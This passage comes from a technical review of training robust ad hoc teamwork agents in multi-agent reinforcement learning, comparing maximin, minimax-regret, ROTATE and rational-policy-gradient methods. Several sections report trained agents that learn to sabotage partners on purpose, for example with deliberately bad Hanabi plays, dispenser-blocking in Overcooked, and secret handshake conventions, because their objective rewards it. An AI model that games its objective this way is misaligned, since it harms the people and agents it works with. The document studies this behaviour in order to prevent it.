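The threshold is 0.59 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.05 at $\beta=1$. Setting $\beta=-0.1$ in the same equation makes the hunter risk-averse and raises the threshold to 0.80. Negative values of $\beta$ therefore represent caution and positive values represent optimism, with the ordinary average in between.

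Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid in which two agents each control one coordinate. The best position carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays from it, and a safer position gives a smaller reward. A risk-neutral method spent most of its time at the safer position, while the optimistic method spent most of its time at the best one. The researchers computed the values exactly, so the difference isn't due to chance in training.

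A second test, in which two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the middle, shows a much smaller advantage for optimism. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 on average, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary decentralised Q-learning 167.1. The gap between the first two is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Ordinary learners reach almost 99% of the best score, which suggests that caution does little harm in this task.

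The version of the method that learns from samples relies on deterministic transitions. If an action can lead to several states, its updates give extra weight to lucky transitions as well as to cooperative partners, even though the agent has no reason to expect good luck. Optimism also can't move a pair away from the safe action once both agents always choose it. If the partner never cooperates, the penalty for imagining that it will is infinite, so the value of cooperating stays at −5 for every $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that their method can stop at any deterministic equilibrium, good or bad.

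### When partners really are unreliable

Zhang and colleagues assume that all agents share a reward and learn together. If a partner comes from another team or has a broken sensor, expecting it to cooperate may not make it more cooperative. The table gives an agent's average reward in the Stag Hunt against partners with a fixed probability of cooperating. Each agent either knows this probability or has learned from long experience with the partner.

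| Agent | Threshold | 30% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation hedge, radius 0.1 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary average | 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Risk-seeking, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.59 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Hysteretic, rates 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.19 | −2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

The ordinary average never does worse than the alternatives here, which must be true whenever the partner's behaviour is fixed and the agent knows it. The hedge loses half a point with a fairly reliable partner. The optimists lose a point with a fairly unreliable partner, and the hysteretic agent loses four points with a partner who rarely cooperates.

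Hedging therefore helps only if the estimate is wrong, and optimism depends on the partner responding. If two risk-seeking hunters with $\beta=0.1$ both start by cooperating 65% of the time, they are above their threshold of 0.59, so both cooperate more and eventually earn 5 each. Two ordinary learners starting at the same rate would drift to the safe action and earn 2 each. A risk-seeking hunter whose partner stays fixed at 65% also keeps cooperating, but earns 1.5 when the safe action would have earned 2.

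## The case for minimising regret over possible partners

In the Stag Hunt, a hedged agent gives up reward with reliable partners, and an optimistic agent loses reward with unreliable ones. Some researchers argue that an agent should still prepare for the worst case, but that the worst case should be the partner with whom its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets with a partner and the most it could have got with that partner. The partner with whom regret is highest may not be the one with whom the agent scores lowest.

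### Return and regret

Suppose an agent can either adapt to its partner's way of working or play safe by working alone. Its partner is either reliable or a saboteur.

| | Return with reliable partner | Return with saboteur | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Play safe | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A maximin agent plays safe because the worst-case payoff is 1 for playing safe and 0 for adapting. It gives up 6 points with the reliable partner to gain 1 with the saboteur, and would do the same if adapting earned 1,000 with the reliable partner.

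Cooperative regret is the best return achievable with a given partner minus the return the agent actually gets with that partner. If $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is the team's return when the agent follows $\pi$ and the partner follows $\sigma$, then

$$R(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\sigma)-J(\pi,\sigma).$$

The best possible return is 10 with the reliable partner and 1 with the saboteur, so the regrets are as follows.

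| | Regret with reliable partner | Regret with saboteur | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Play safe | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, which here means adapting. If it can randomise, it adapts with probability 6/7, which limits its expected regret to about 0.86 with either partner.

The choice between return and regret matters only when the agent plans for a worst case. If the probabilities of meeting each partner are known, the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret, because the best achievable return with each partner doesn't depend on what the agent does.

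Minimax regret doesn't always favour cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag has a regret of 7 if the partner always hunts hare, while hunting hare has a regret of 3 if the partner always hunts stag. A minimax-regret agent that must commit to one action therefore hunts hare, as a maximin agent does. If it can randomise, it hunts stag 30% of the time and has an expected regret of 2.1 with either partner.

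Unlike maximin, minimising worst-case regret can also make an agent change its choice because of a new option it doesn't use, which is odd. Suppose the agent in the first example is given a third option, calling for help, which earns 0 with the reliable partner and 8 with the saboteur. The best return with the saboteur is now 8, so the worst regret is 8 for adapting, 7 for playing safe and 10 for calling for help. An agent that must commit to one option therefore switches from adapting to playing safe.

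### An adversary that chooses the prior

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, build training methods on both measures. They start with a finite pool of partner policies and a prior $\beta$, which gives each partner a probability. An ordinary Bayesian agent maximises its average return under a prior that reflects its beliefs. In the minimax-Bayes approach, an adversary chooses the prior instead, and the agent and the adversary move without seeing each other's choice. The two versions of the game are

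$$\max_\pi\min_\beta\sum_\sigma\beta(\sigma)J(\pi,\sigma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\max_\beta\sum_\sigma\beta(\sigma)R(\pi,\sigma).$$

The solution to the first game guarantees the agent a minimum average return under any prior over the pool, and no other policy guarantees more. The solution to the second game gives the corresponding upper limit on regret. Both guarantees also hold for each partner separately, because the adversary can put all the probability on one partner.

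The equilibrium policy has this guarantee, but another best response to the worst prior may not. In the first example, the worst prior for regret gives the reliable partner a probability of 1/7. Under that prior, adapting and playing safe both earn 10/7 on average. Always playing safe is therefore a best response, but its regret with the reliable partner is 6.

The training algorithm looks for the equilibrium by adjusting both sides a little at a time. It starts with a random policy and a uniform prior, then repeats three steps:

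1. Estimate the agent's return with each partner. In the regret version, subtract this from the return of a policy trained specifically for that partner.
2. Shift the prior towards partners with low returns, or towards partners with high regret.
3. Improve the agent's average return under the current prior.

Suppose the agent in the example adapts half the time. Its returns are 7 with the reliable partner and 0.5 with the saboteur, so the maximin version shifts the prior towards the saboteur. The agent's regrets are 3 and 0.5, so the regret version shifts the prior towards the reliable partner, with whom the agent has more to learn.

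Minimising regret also addresses a weakness of maximin, where the adversary can stop the agent from learning anything by choosing a partner with whom every policy scores badly. Such a partner produces zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it. But the regret version takes more computation because it needs a best response to every partner. Villin and colleagues therefore keep the maximin version too, assuming that the agent's policy makes some difference to the return with every partner. This assumption is weak enough that the saboteur in the example meets it, since the agent scores 1 by playing safe and 0 by adapting, and maximin still gives up 6 points with the reliable partner. Villin and colleagues also consider maximin better when results below some level are unacceptable, as in surgery.

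The theory is less secure when several copies of the agent play together, which the method allows. The proof that the game has an equilibrium value treats a randomised policy as an average of deterministic ones. Suppose there are two objects, and two identical agents must each fetch a different one at the same time. Any deterministic policy sends both agents to the same object and scores 0, but if each agent tosses its own coin, they succeed half the time. The randomised policy's return is therefore not an average of the deterministic policies' returns. The convergence result for the algorithm also covers only a single learning agent, so in training Villin and colleagues replace the other copies with older, fixed versions.

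The guarantee extends to new partners who resemble someone in the pool. If every new partner's action probabilities differ from a known partner's by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state, the worst return falls by at most $\epsilon T^2r/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $r$ the largest reward in absolute value. The bound on regret is twice as large. Both bounds grow with the square of the game's length, while the total reward grows only in proportion to it. In a 1,000-step game with no negative rewards, the bound on return is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.002.

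### Results with a fixed pool

Villin and colleagues first tested the methods on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation earns each player 4 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The training pool had nine partners, including one that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat. The test used 512 new partners with $\epsilon=0.5$. Even in this small game, the bound gives no useful guarantee, because it allows the worst return to fall by 11.25 from a guaranteed 3, and no return can be below 0.

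The results still matched the theory. With the new partners, the maximin agent had the highest worst-case return, at 3.00, and the minimax-regret agent had the lowest worst-case regret, at 4.35. The maximin agent's worst-case regret was 9.00, higher than the 5.20 of a random policy. When two copies of an agent defect in every round, each loses the same 9.00, because it earns 3 instead of 12. The maximin agent mostly defected. Its adversary kept pairing it with a pure defector, so it never learned what to do with a cooperative partner. Its average return was still the highest of any method, but that isn't evidence of good teamwork, because the Prisoner's Dilemma rewards exploiting cooperators.

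The harder test was a cooking game from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games. Two cooks, each with a partial view of the kitchen, deliver tomato soup. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners in separate groups, giving them different attitudes to risk and levels of concern for others' rewards. The two minimax methods and best-response training used this pool, but best-response training kept the prior uniform. Self-play didn't use the pool, and neither did fictitious play, in which the agent trains with its own past versions. The table gives averages over two kitchens and three training runs.

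| Method | New partners: average return | New partners: worst return | New partners: worst regret | Melting Pot partners: average return | Melting Pot partners: worst return | Melting Pot partners: worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Best response to uniform prior | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
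| Fictitious play | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 | 294.8 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

Both minimax methods did better than the others on every measure, which supports paying attention to difficult partners. The results don't support preferring regret to return, since the maximin agent beat the minimax-regret agent on five of the six measures, including worst regret with the Melting Pot partners.

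Villin and colleagues suggest that their approximate best responses may have made the regret estimates too inaccurate. They also suspect that an adaptive prior works as a curriculum, and results on the training partners support this. The maximin agent averaged 266.9 with those partners, compared with 209.7 for the agent trained on the uniform prior, even though the uniform agent was trained to maximise that average. If both agents had been fully trained, the uniform agent would have scored at least as high, so at least part of the maximin agent's advantage comes from faster learning.

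### Generating new partners

An adversary that reweights ten partners can't prepare the agent for a convention none of them uses. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary create new partners instead. The method, also called ROTATE, alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, ROTATE freezes the agent and trains a new partner from scratch together with a companion. The companion learns the best response to the partner. The partner learns to widen the gap between its return with the companion and its return with the agent. This gap is an estimate of the agent's regret. In the second phase, ROTATE adds the new partner to a store of all earlier partners and trains the agent with partners drawn uniformly from the store.

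So only the partner generator is adversarial. The agent maximises its average return over the stored partners, which is the same as minimising its average regret. Wang and colleagues chose to sample these partners uniformly because some regret cannot be removed. If the two objects must again be different, and one partner always fetches the first while another always fetches the second, no policy can suit both in a single step. Sampling by worst regret could keep returning the agent to such conflicts and stop it from learning anything else.

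### Partners that cooperate only with their companions

The main objection to maximising regret is that a partner can produce high regret without teaching the agent anything useful. For example, a partner might cooperate only if it sees a secret signal at the start, and otherwise sabotage the game. Researchers call this a handshake convention. If the partner scores 10 with its companion and 0 with the agent, the regret is 10. The agent earns nothing unless it finds the signal by chance, and the signal is useless with anyone else. Wang and colleagues describe such sabotage in the card game Hanabi, where partners deliberately played unplayable cards.

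The saboteur in the first example was easier to handle because nobody can score more than 1 with it, so the agent's regret is also at most 1. Minimising regret therefore gives little weight to saboteurs that undermine everyone, but it makes those that undermine only some agents look like excellent training partners.

A regret-maximising partner may also play badly with everyone. Wang and colleagues show this with a game where the partner chooses X or Y and the agent chooses A or B. X earns 5 whatever the agent does. Y earns 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The agent can't make a mistake with X, so only Y can produce regret. A partner trained to maximise regret therefore chooses Y, although this lowers everyone's return.

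The first remedy is to reward the partner for what it achieves with its companion as well. It then maximises regret plus $\lambda$ times its return with a best response, and Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\sigma)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}J_{\max}+\frac{1}{\lambda+1}J_{\min}.$$

Here $J_{\max}$ is the highest return any pair can achieve, and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest return any partner can impose on the current agent. In the X and Y game, if the agent always chooses B and $\lambda=1$, the partner must be capable of a return of at least 2.5, which rules out a partner that always chooses Y.

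But this condition applies only from the start of an episode. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen. It cooks well but stops working if someone comes too close. The chef's companion keeps its distance, so the pair scores highly and the chef passes the test. If an agent does come too close, nobody can finish a dish for the rest of the episode.

### Mixing states from self-play and cross-play

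To remove the incentive for this, ROTATE also measures regret from the middle of episodes. The partner plays four kinds of episode.

| Starting state | Who plays with the partner from there | What raises the partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an episode | Companion | High return |
| Start of an episode | Agent | Low return |
| State reached with the agent | Companion | High return |
| State reached with the companion | Agent | Low return |

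The third row discourages sabotage. Suppose the chef and its companion score 10 from the start, while the agent scores 2 before triggering the stop. Regret from the start is 8. From the stopped state, neither the companion nor the agent can score, so regret there is 0. If the chef instead kept working in a way the agent didn't understand, the companion might still score 6 from that state and the agent only 1, so regret would be 5 and the agent would have something to learn.

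The fourth row discourages handshakes because the agent takes over after the companion may already have given the signal. If the partner then cooperated with anyone, it would create little regret from that state.

If $R(s)$ is the agent's regret from state $s$ and $J^*(s)$ is the best return anyone could get with the partner from there, the full objective is

$$2\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{both}}[R(s)]+\lambda_1\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{cross-play}}[J^*(s)]+\lambda_2\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{self-play}}[J^*(s)].$$

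"Cross-play" refers to states the partner reaches with the agent, "self-play" to states it reaches with its companion, and "both" to an equal mix of the two. Wang and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on the partner's competence across these states. The bound is on an average, so a partner could still sabotage play in rarely visited states. It also assumes that the partner maximises the objective exactly, whereas the neural networks ROTATE trains do so only approximately.

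A small game with three actions tests the idea. Two players earn 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if they mismatch. If either chooses S, the team loses 1 and the game ends. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of an episode chose S almost every time in more than a third of the game's 341 non-terminal states, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. Rewarding competence only from the start was less effective. Even with a weight of 5, the average probability of choosing S was 0.21.

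### ROTATE's results

Wang and colleagues tested the method in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents collect apples on a grid, and in five *Overcooked* kitchens. Each task had 9 to 13 unfamiliar test partners, some trained by other methods and some programmed by hand. The table compares ROTATE with three alternatives. CoMeDi, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, builds a varied set of partners, then trains an agent on it. PAIRED measures regret only from the start of an episode. "Minimum return" uses ROTATE's alternating scheme but trains partners to minimise the agent's return. The foraging figures are percentages of apples eaten, and the rest are returns, averaged over six training runs.

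| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six tasks, although its lead over CoMeDi was small in three of them. Training against minimum return did worst in foraging and Forced Coordination, where teamwork is essential, and best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can prepare soup alone. In most tasks it also did poorly with the least compatible test partner, the case it is designed for. In foraging, for example, its lowest return with any test partner was 15% of the estimated maximum, compared with 79% for ROTATE.

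This looks inconsistent with the earlier cooking results, where maximin return did better than minimax regret. A likely explanation is that Villin and colleagues' adversary could only choose among partners who had learned to cook, so even the worst of them was worth learning from. An adversary that can invent partners to minimise return is rewarded for inventing saboteurs. If so, worst-case return is a reasonable measure when the set contains only sensible partners, but it fails when the adversary can invent any partner. The two papers also used different training methods and test partners, so comparing them can't settle the question.

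The evidence that ROTATE avoids handshakes is fairly good. Wang and colleagues gradually replaced each partner's actions with random ones and checked whether the return dropped suddenly. If a partner required a particular sequence of five opening moves, 10% noise could break it in as many as 41% of episodes. In Counter Circuit, that much noise lowered the average return only from 140.6 to 140.4. They also found recognisable strategies there, such as passing onions across the counter or always walking clockwise, and no deliberate blocking. In foraging, 2 of the 30 partners did nothing.

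It is less clear that mixing states explains the strong benchmark results, because adding the competence reward to regret from the start of an episode narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four of the six tasks. The regret estimates are also rough. When Wang and colleagues retrained companions for five Counter Circuit partners with twice the training budget, one new companion scored 23.4 more than the original and another scored 29.1 less. These differences are large relative to the regrets that ROTATE found in Counter Circuit, which peaked at only 25 to 50.

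The designer still has to decide how cooperative the partners should be. Like the radius of an uncertainty set, the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how difficult a partner the agent prepares for. Intermediate values gave the best test results in three tasks, while higher values were better in the other three.

### Choosing partners by what the agent can learn

In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) use neither regret nor the companion. Their method creates partners by mixing the agent's own policy with biased random behaviour, then selects those with whom the agent's results vary enough to suggest that the agent is close to learning something.

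The idea is simplest in a task that either succeeds or fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when its partner makes it always fail or always succeed. A partner that reliably sabotages the agent therefore scores zero, even if it would cooperate perfectly with a companion. Scoring partners by variance answers the handshake objection more directly than ROTATE does, and it doesn't require training a best response.

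Variance doesn't distinguish lack of skill from bad luck. Suppose a partner tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether the team will succeed. The variance is as high as it can be, but the agent has nothing to learn, and regret is zero because no other policy could do better. This could matter in practice, since the method builds partners partly from random behaviour.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) presented a later version under the same title at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They report consistently strong results compared with methods both with and without a population of partners, in foraging, *Overcooked* and the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, which pairs agents with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) had found in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that existing agents and curriculum methods struggled with this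 combination. When a program can generate kitchens, the new method can select the partner and the kitchen together.

### The range of partners

Each method prepares an agent only for the kinds of partner that the method can produce. Villin and colleagues' pool avoids deliberate handshakes because its partners never earn reward for hurting the agent. But partners from one training group may share conventions that outsiders don't know, and the adversary can't add a convention that every group lacks. ROTATE can search for new conventions, within the limits of its training and competence weights. Unsupervised partner design mixes the agent's own policy with noise, which can vary how reliable and predictable a partner is but seems less likely to produce a coherent strategy the agent has never used.

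Simply adding more partners doesn't solve this. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) argue in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that a robust agent must be able to reproduce a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. An agent therefore learns the same response from two partners that behave differently if that response is best for both, but it may need different responses to two partners that behave almost identically.

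None of these methods is designed for a compromised teammate. ROTATE's test partners were all competent by construction, and its objective steers the generator away from sabotage. A team that expects faults or attacks needs a different approach, such as the Bayesian beliefs about hidden types that Li and colleagues use.

A wider range of partners isn't always better either. Suppose the set in the ten-lever game contains a partner for every lever. An agent that minimises its worst regret over one round pulls each 1-point lever about 11% of the time and the 0.9-point lever only about 1% of the time, because missing a partner there loses slightly less. Yet two sensible strangers would choose the 0.9-point lever. If the set contains only strangers who understand the game, minimax regret and maximin both choose that lever every time.

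## Does a hostile partner teach a team anything?

An agent can learn from a hostile partner only if some other behaviour would have earned it more reward. This is usually true of opponents in zero-sum games. In a team, an adversary rewarded for lowering the team's return can often make the team fail whatever the agent does, so all the agent's options look equally bad.

### The action that ruins the game

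Lauffer and colleagues show the problem in a one-step game with a shared reward. The learner chooses a row and the adversary chooses a column.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Plain adversarial training rewards the adversary for minimising the learner's return, so the adversary always chooses E. The learner then gets −1 whether it chooses A or B, so no change to its policy improves its return.

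In this game, a learner that always chooses A earns nothing with a partner who chooses D. It could learn to choose A and B equally often, which would earn an average of 0.5 with any partner who keeps to C and D. But the adversary never gives it a reason to change, because the adversary always chooses E, which does more damage than C or D.

Lauffer and colleagues call the adversary's behaviour self-sabotage. An agent self-sabotages when it acts against its own interest in the underlying game because its training objective rewards it for hurting its partner.

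### Partners trained to be incompatible

Researchers had already run into self-sabotage when they used adversarial diversity to build varied training partners. This method trains a population of agents to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play with each other. If two agents do well with their own copies but fail together, they should be using different conventions.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, derive the objective from a bound. Let $D$ be a set of conventions, and let $S(D)$ be the average score when each test partner plays with its best match in $D$. If a new convention $\pi$ joins the set, then

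$$S(D\cup\{\pi\})\ \ge\ S(D)+p(\pi)\Big[J(\pi,\pi)-\max_{\pi'\in D}J(\pi,\pi')\Big],$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the probability that a test partner actually uses $\pi$. The training objective keeps the bracket and drops $p(\pi)$, which is what makes sabotage pay. An agent that scores 10 with its own copy and wrecks the game with everyone else has a bracket of 10, but hardly anyone will ever meet such a partner, so adding it to the set gains almost nothing.

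Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. They trained each agent with copies of itself in three quarters of its games and with an existing Hanabi agent in the rest, where they reversed the reward. Their method is a simpler version of LIPO, which Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues published the same year. The resulting agents averaged almost 24 points out of 25 in self-play and practically zero with the agent they had trained against.

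Cui and colleagues then counted how often these agents played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. Three failed plays end the game with a score of 0. The agents made between 1.1 and 2.4 such plays per game with the partner they had trained against, and about 1.6 with partners they had never met. A skilled agent playing with its own copy makes about 0.06. So the agents had learned to recognise when their partner wasn't a copy of themselves and then lose on purpose. Cui and colleagues call adapting to partners that do this a "non-goal".

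The ADVERSITY method prevents the agent from knowing whether it is playing with its own copy or with the other agent. At each training step, it randomly picks which of the two makes the next move and samples hidden cards consistent with how that partner plays. Knowingly bad plays fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 per game. An agent trained to be incompatible with a partner that prefers to hint card ranks scored 2.2 with that partner but about 20 with two of the three other existing agents. The agent that the simpler method trained against the same partner scored at most 1.1 with any of the four. This difference suggests that the ADVERSITY agent learned an unusual convention rather than sabotage, since a saboteur fails with nearly all partners.

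ADVERSITY needs hidden information, which many games lack. Sarkar and colleagues' CoMeDi instead switches to self-play at a random point during an episode, so an agent that has ruined the game by then loses its own reward. ROTATE later used a similar mixture of starting states.

### Counting sabotage

Sabotage is easy to count in Hanabi, where the hints show which plays are hopeless, but in most games it is hard to distinguish from incompetence. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) built an easily recognised form of sabotage into a simple game. Two particles must meet at any of four checkpoints, and the episode ends early if either leaves the playing area. Leaving has no legitimate use, so the share of cross-play episodes that end early measures sabotage.

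They trained eight agents, one after another, with each of three methods. The third method, XPM-Sim, uses a model of the game to simulate self-play from every state that two mismatched agents reach, whereas CoMeDi uses one state per episode.

| Method | Share of cross-play episodes with sabotage | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 59% | 2.1 | −130.7 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.7 | −114.0 |
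| XPM-Sim | 1.1% | 21.5 | −114.5 |

CoMeDi and XPM-Sim have nearly the same cross-play return but differ eightfold in sabotage, so a low cross-play score isn't enough to tell whether agents have found different conventions or are sabotaging the game. CoMeDi's first six agents never left the area, while the seventh did so in 17.5% of episodes and the eighth in 57%. The later agents may have run out of new conventions, since there are only four meeting points, leaving sabotage as the only way to differ. These percentages are a lower bound on sabotage, since an agent can also refuse to meet its partner without leaving the area.

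Minimising cross-play scores is still a common way to make partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) generates some of its teammates with BRDiv, which rewards each partner for scoring badly with agents trained to work with the other partners.

Lauffer and colleagues argue that mixing starting states can't solve the problem in general. Their counterexample has only one state.

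| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Two conventions are available, A with C and B with F. Each scores 1 in self-play, and mismatched players score 0. Adversarial diversity favors A with D and B with E, which score 0.9 in self-play and −1 in cross-play. With a cross-play weight of 0.25, each of these pairs scores 1.15 on the training objective, while A with C and B with F each score 1. Yet C earns more than D with every partner, and F earns more than E. With the same payoffs, ROTATE's partner would choose E over F against an agent that always plays A, unless its two competence weights added up to more than 18.

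Sabotage prevents an agent from learning only when the agent has no better reply. In this game, a partner who plays E still teaches an agent that plays A to switch to B, which raises the return from −1 to 0.9.

### Requiring the adversary to suit someone

The remedy that Lauffer and colleagues propose is rationality-preserving policy optimisation. An adversary may pursue any objective $O_i$, but its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might follow:

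$$\max_{\pi_i}\,O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some }\pi'.$$

In the first game, C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B. E is never a best response, because C and D each earn more than E whichever row the learner chooses. If the learner always plays A, the adversary's most damaging permitted action is D, and the learner gains by playing B more often. Training settles when the learner plays A and B equally often, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.5 with any permitted partner. In a zero-sum game the constraint makes no difference, because the most harmful opponent already satisfies it.

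An adversary limited to best replies can still be hostile. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, the adversary does the most damage by never giving way. This is also the best reply to a partner who gives way, so the constraint allows it, and the learner learns to give way.

The constraint can also exclude partners from whom an agent would learn something, as in another of the paper's examples.

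| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is the only rational choice for the adversary here, and against E the learner earns 1 with either row. Since every policy does equally well, the learner may settle on always playing A, which earns nothing with a partner who plays D by mistake. An unconstrained adversary would switch between C and D, and the learner could guarantee 0.45 by mixing A and B evenly. The constraint therefore works better for teams whose partners are competent but unfamiliar than for teams whose partners make mistakes.

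### Rational policy gradient

The constraint is hard to enforce directly, because checking it means searching for a partner that the adversary's policy would suit. Rational policy gradient (RPG) trains such a partner, called the manipulator, alongside the adversary. The adversary is no longer rewarded for hurting the learner, only for scoring well with the manipulator. The manipulator is trained to hurt the learner, but can do so only by changing what the adversary learns from training with it.

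One round of training has four steps:

1. A copy of the adversary practises with the manipulator for a few updates, each of which raises the copy's own return.
2. The updated copy plays with the learner.
3. The manipulator changes its policy so that the same practice would have produced a copy with whom the learner scores less.
4. The real adversary takes one update with the manipulator, and the learner takes one with the adversary.

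The first step is the lookahead. In the third step, the algorithm differentiates through the copy's updates to calculate how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would have changed what the copy learned. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this technique, called opponent shaping, in 2017.

Suppose in the first game the learner always plays A, and the adversary starts by choosing evenly among C, D and E, so the learner averages 0. If the manipulator plays A, one gradient step of size 1 on the adversary's softmax policy makes C more likely and E less likely, and the learner's average rises to 0.22. If the manipulator plays B, the step favours D, and the average rises only to 0.09. The manipulator therefore moves towards B. With enough practice the adversary always plays D, which brings the learner's average back to 0 and gives the learner a reason to try B. The manipulator can't teach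 the adversary to play E, because E earns the adversary the least whatever the manipulator plays.

A longer lookahead also makes training more stable. Without it, the learner and the adversary can cycle around the even mixture of A and B, each responding to the other. A manipulator that looks several updates ahead can account for how the learner would respond to a change.

Because the adversary practises with the manipulator and then plays with the learner, it might play badly with the learner only because the learner's behaviour confuses it, and the manipulator could exploit that confusion. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add partner-play regularisation, which gives the adversary a small reward, with weight $\epsilon$, for cooperating with the learner. If the learner plays A and the manipulator plays B, the adversary values D at $1-\epsilon$ and C at $\epsilon$, so the manipulator keeps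 its influence as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half. In practice, Lauffer and colleagues found that weights of 0.05 to 0.1 worked best for producing diverse agents and 0.1 to 0.2 for robust ones.

The method takes a lot of computation. Ordinary adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as self-play, and the RPG version takes about three times as long again. The estimates of higher-order gradients are noisy and need large batches. Lauffer and colleagues also say in an earlier draft that badly chosen settings could make a manipulator collapse and earn very little reward, so the adversary would learn little from it.

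### Results in the kitchen

The clearest result comes from Cramped Room, the smallest of the standard *Overcooked* kitchens.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

Videos of cross-play show the first two methods' agents standing in front of the plate dispenser, so nobody can serve a dish. From the scores alone, it would look as if these methods had found very different ways to cook. The RPG agents don't block the dispenser, and they work together perfectly.

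One experiment by Lauffer and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that the kitchen allows very little real diversity. They used RPG to search for a rational partner with which a fixed self-play agent would do badly. The agent scored 240 with its own copy but only 4.6 with the partner they found. The fixed agent's convention was for the two cooks to pass each other clockwise, but the new partner went anticlockwise, so each stood waiting for the other to move. Both directions are reasonable, so the kitchen allows at least two incompatible conventions. A score of 240 in cross-play might therefore mean that the RPG agents learned to cope with either direction, which would be good for robustness but is not evidence that only one way of cooking exists.

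The search is also unreliable. The earlier draft reports that it succeeded with only two of five random seeds, reaching 4.6 and 15.1.

These findings cast doubt on other reports of diversity in the same kitchen. Loo and colleagues trained agents with a learned model of the game. The agents served 10.2 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play, a gap they present as evidence of diverse conventions. But they counted sabotage only in the particle game, so some of the gap may come from agents blocking each other.

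### Two attacks that disagree

Lauffer and colleagues tested robustness in STORM, a grid game where two agents collect red and green coins and then meet. At each meeting, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both agents earn 1 if the colours match. Lauffer and colleagues hid each agent's position from its partner so that the agents couldn't simply react to each other. They trained learners in several ways, froze them, and trained new attackers against each one.

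Several of the methods use PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020 for designing training environments. When applied to partners, it trains an adversarial partner to do well with one agent, the antagonist, and badly with the learner. Like other regret-maximising partners, this one can succeed by sabotaging only the learner, so Lauffer and colleagues add a manipulator here too.

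The two attacks in the table search over rational partners, one to minimize the learner's return and the other to maximize its regret.

| Learner's training | Reward at end of training | Lowest-return attack | Highest-regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
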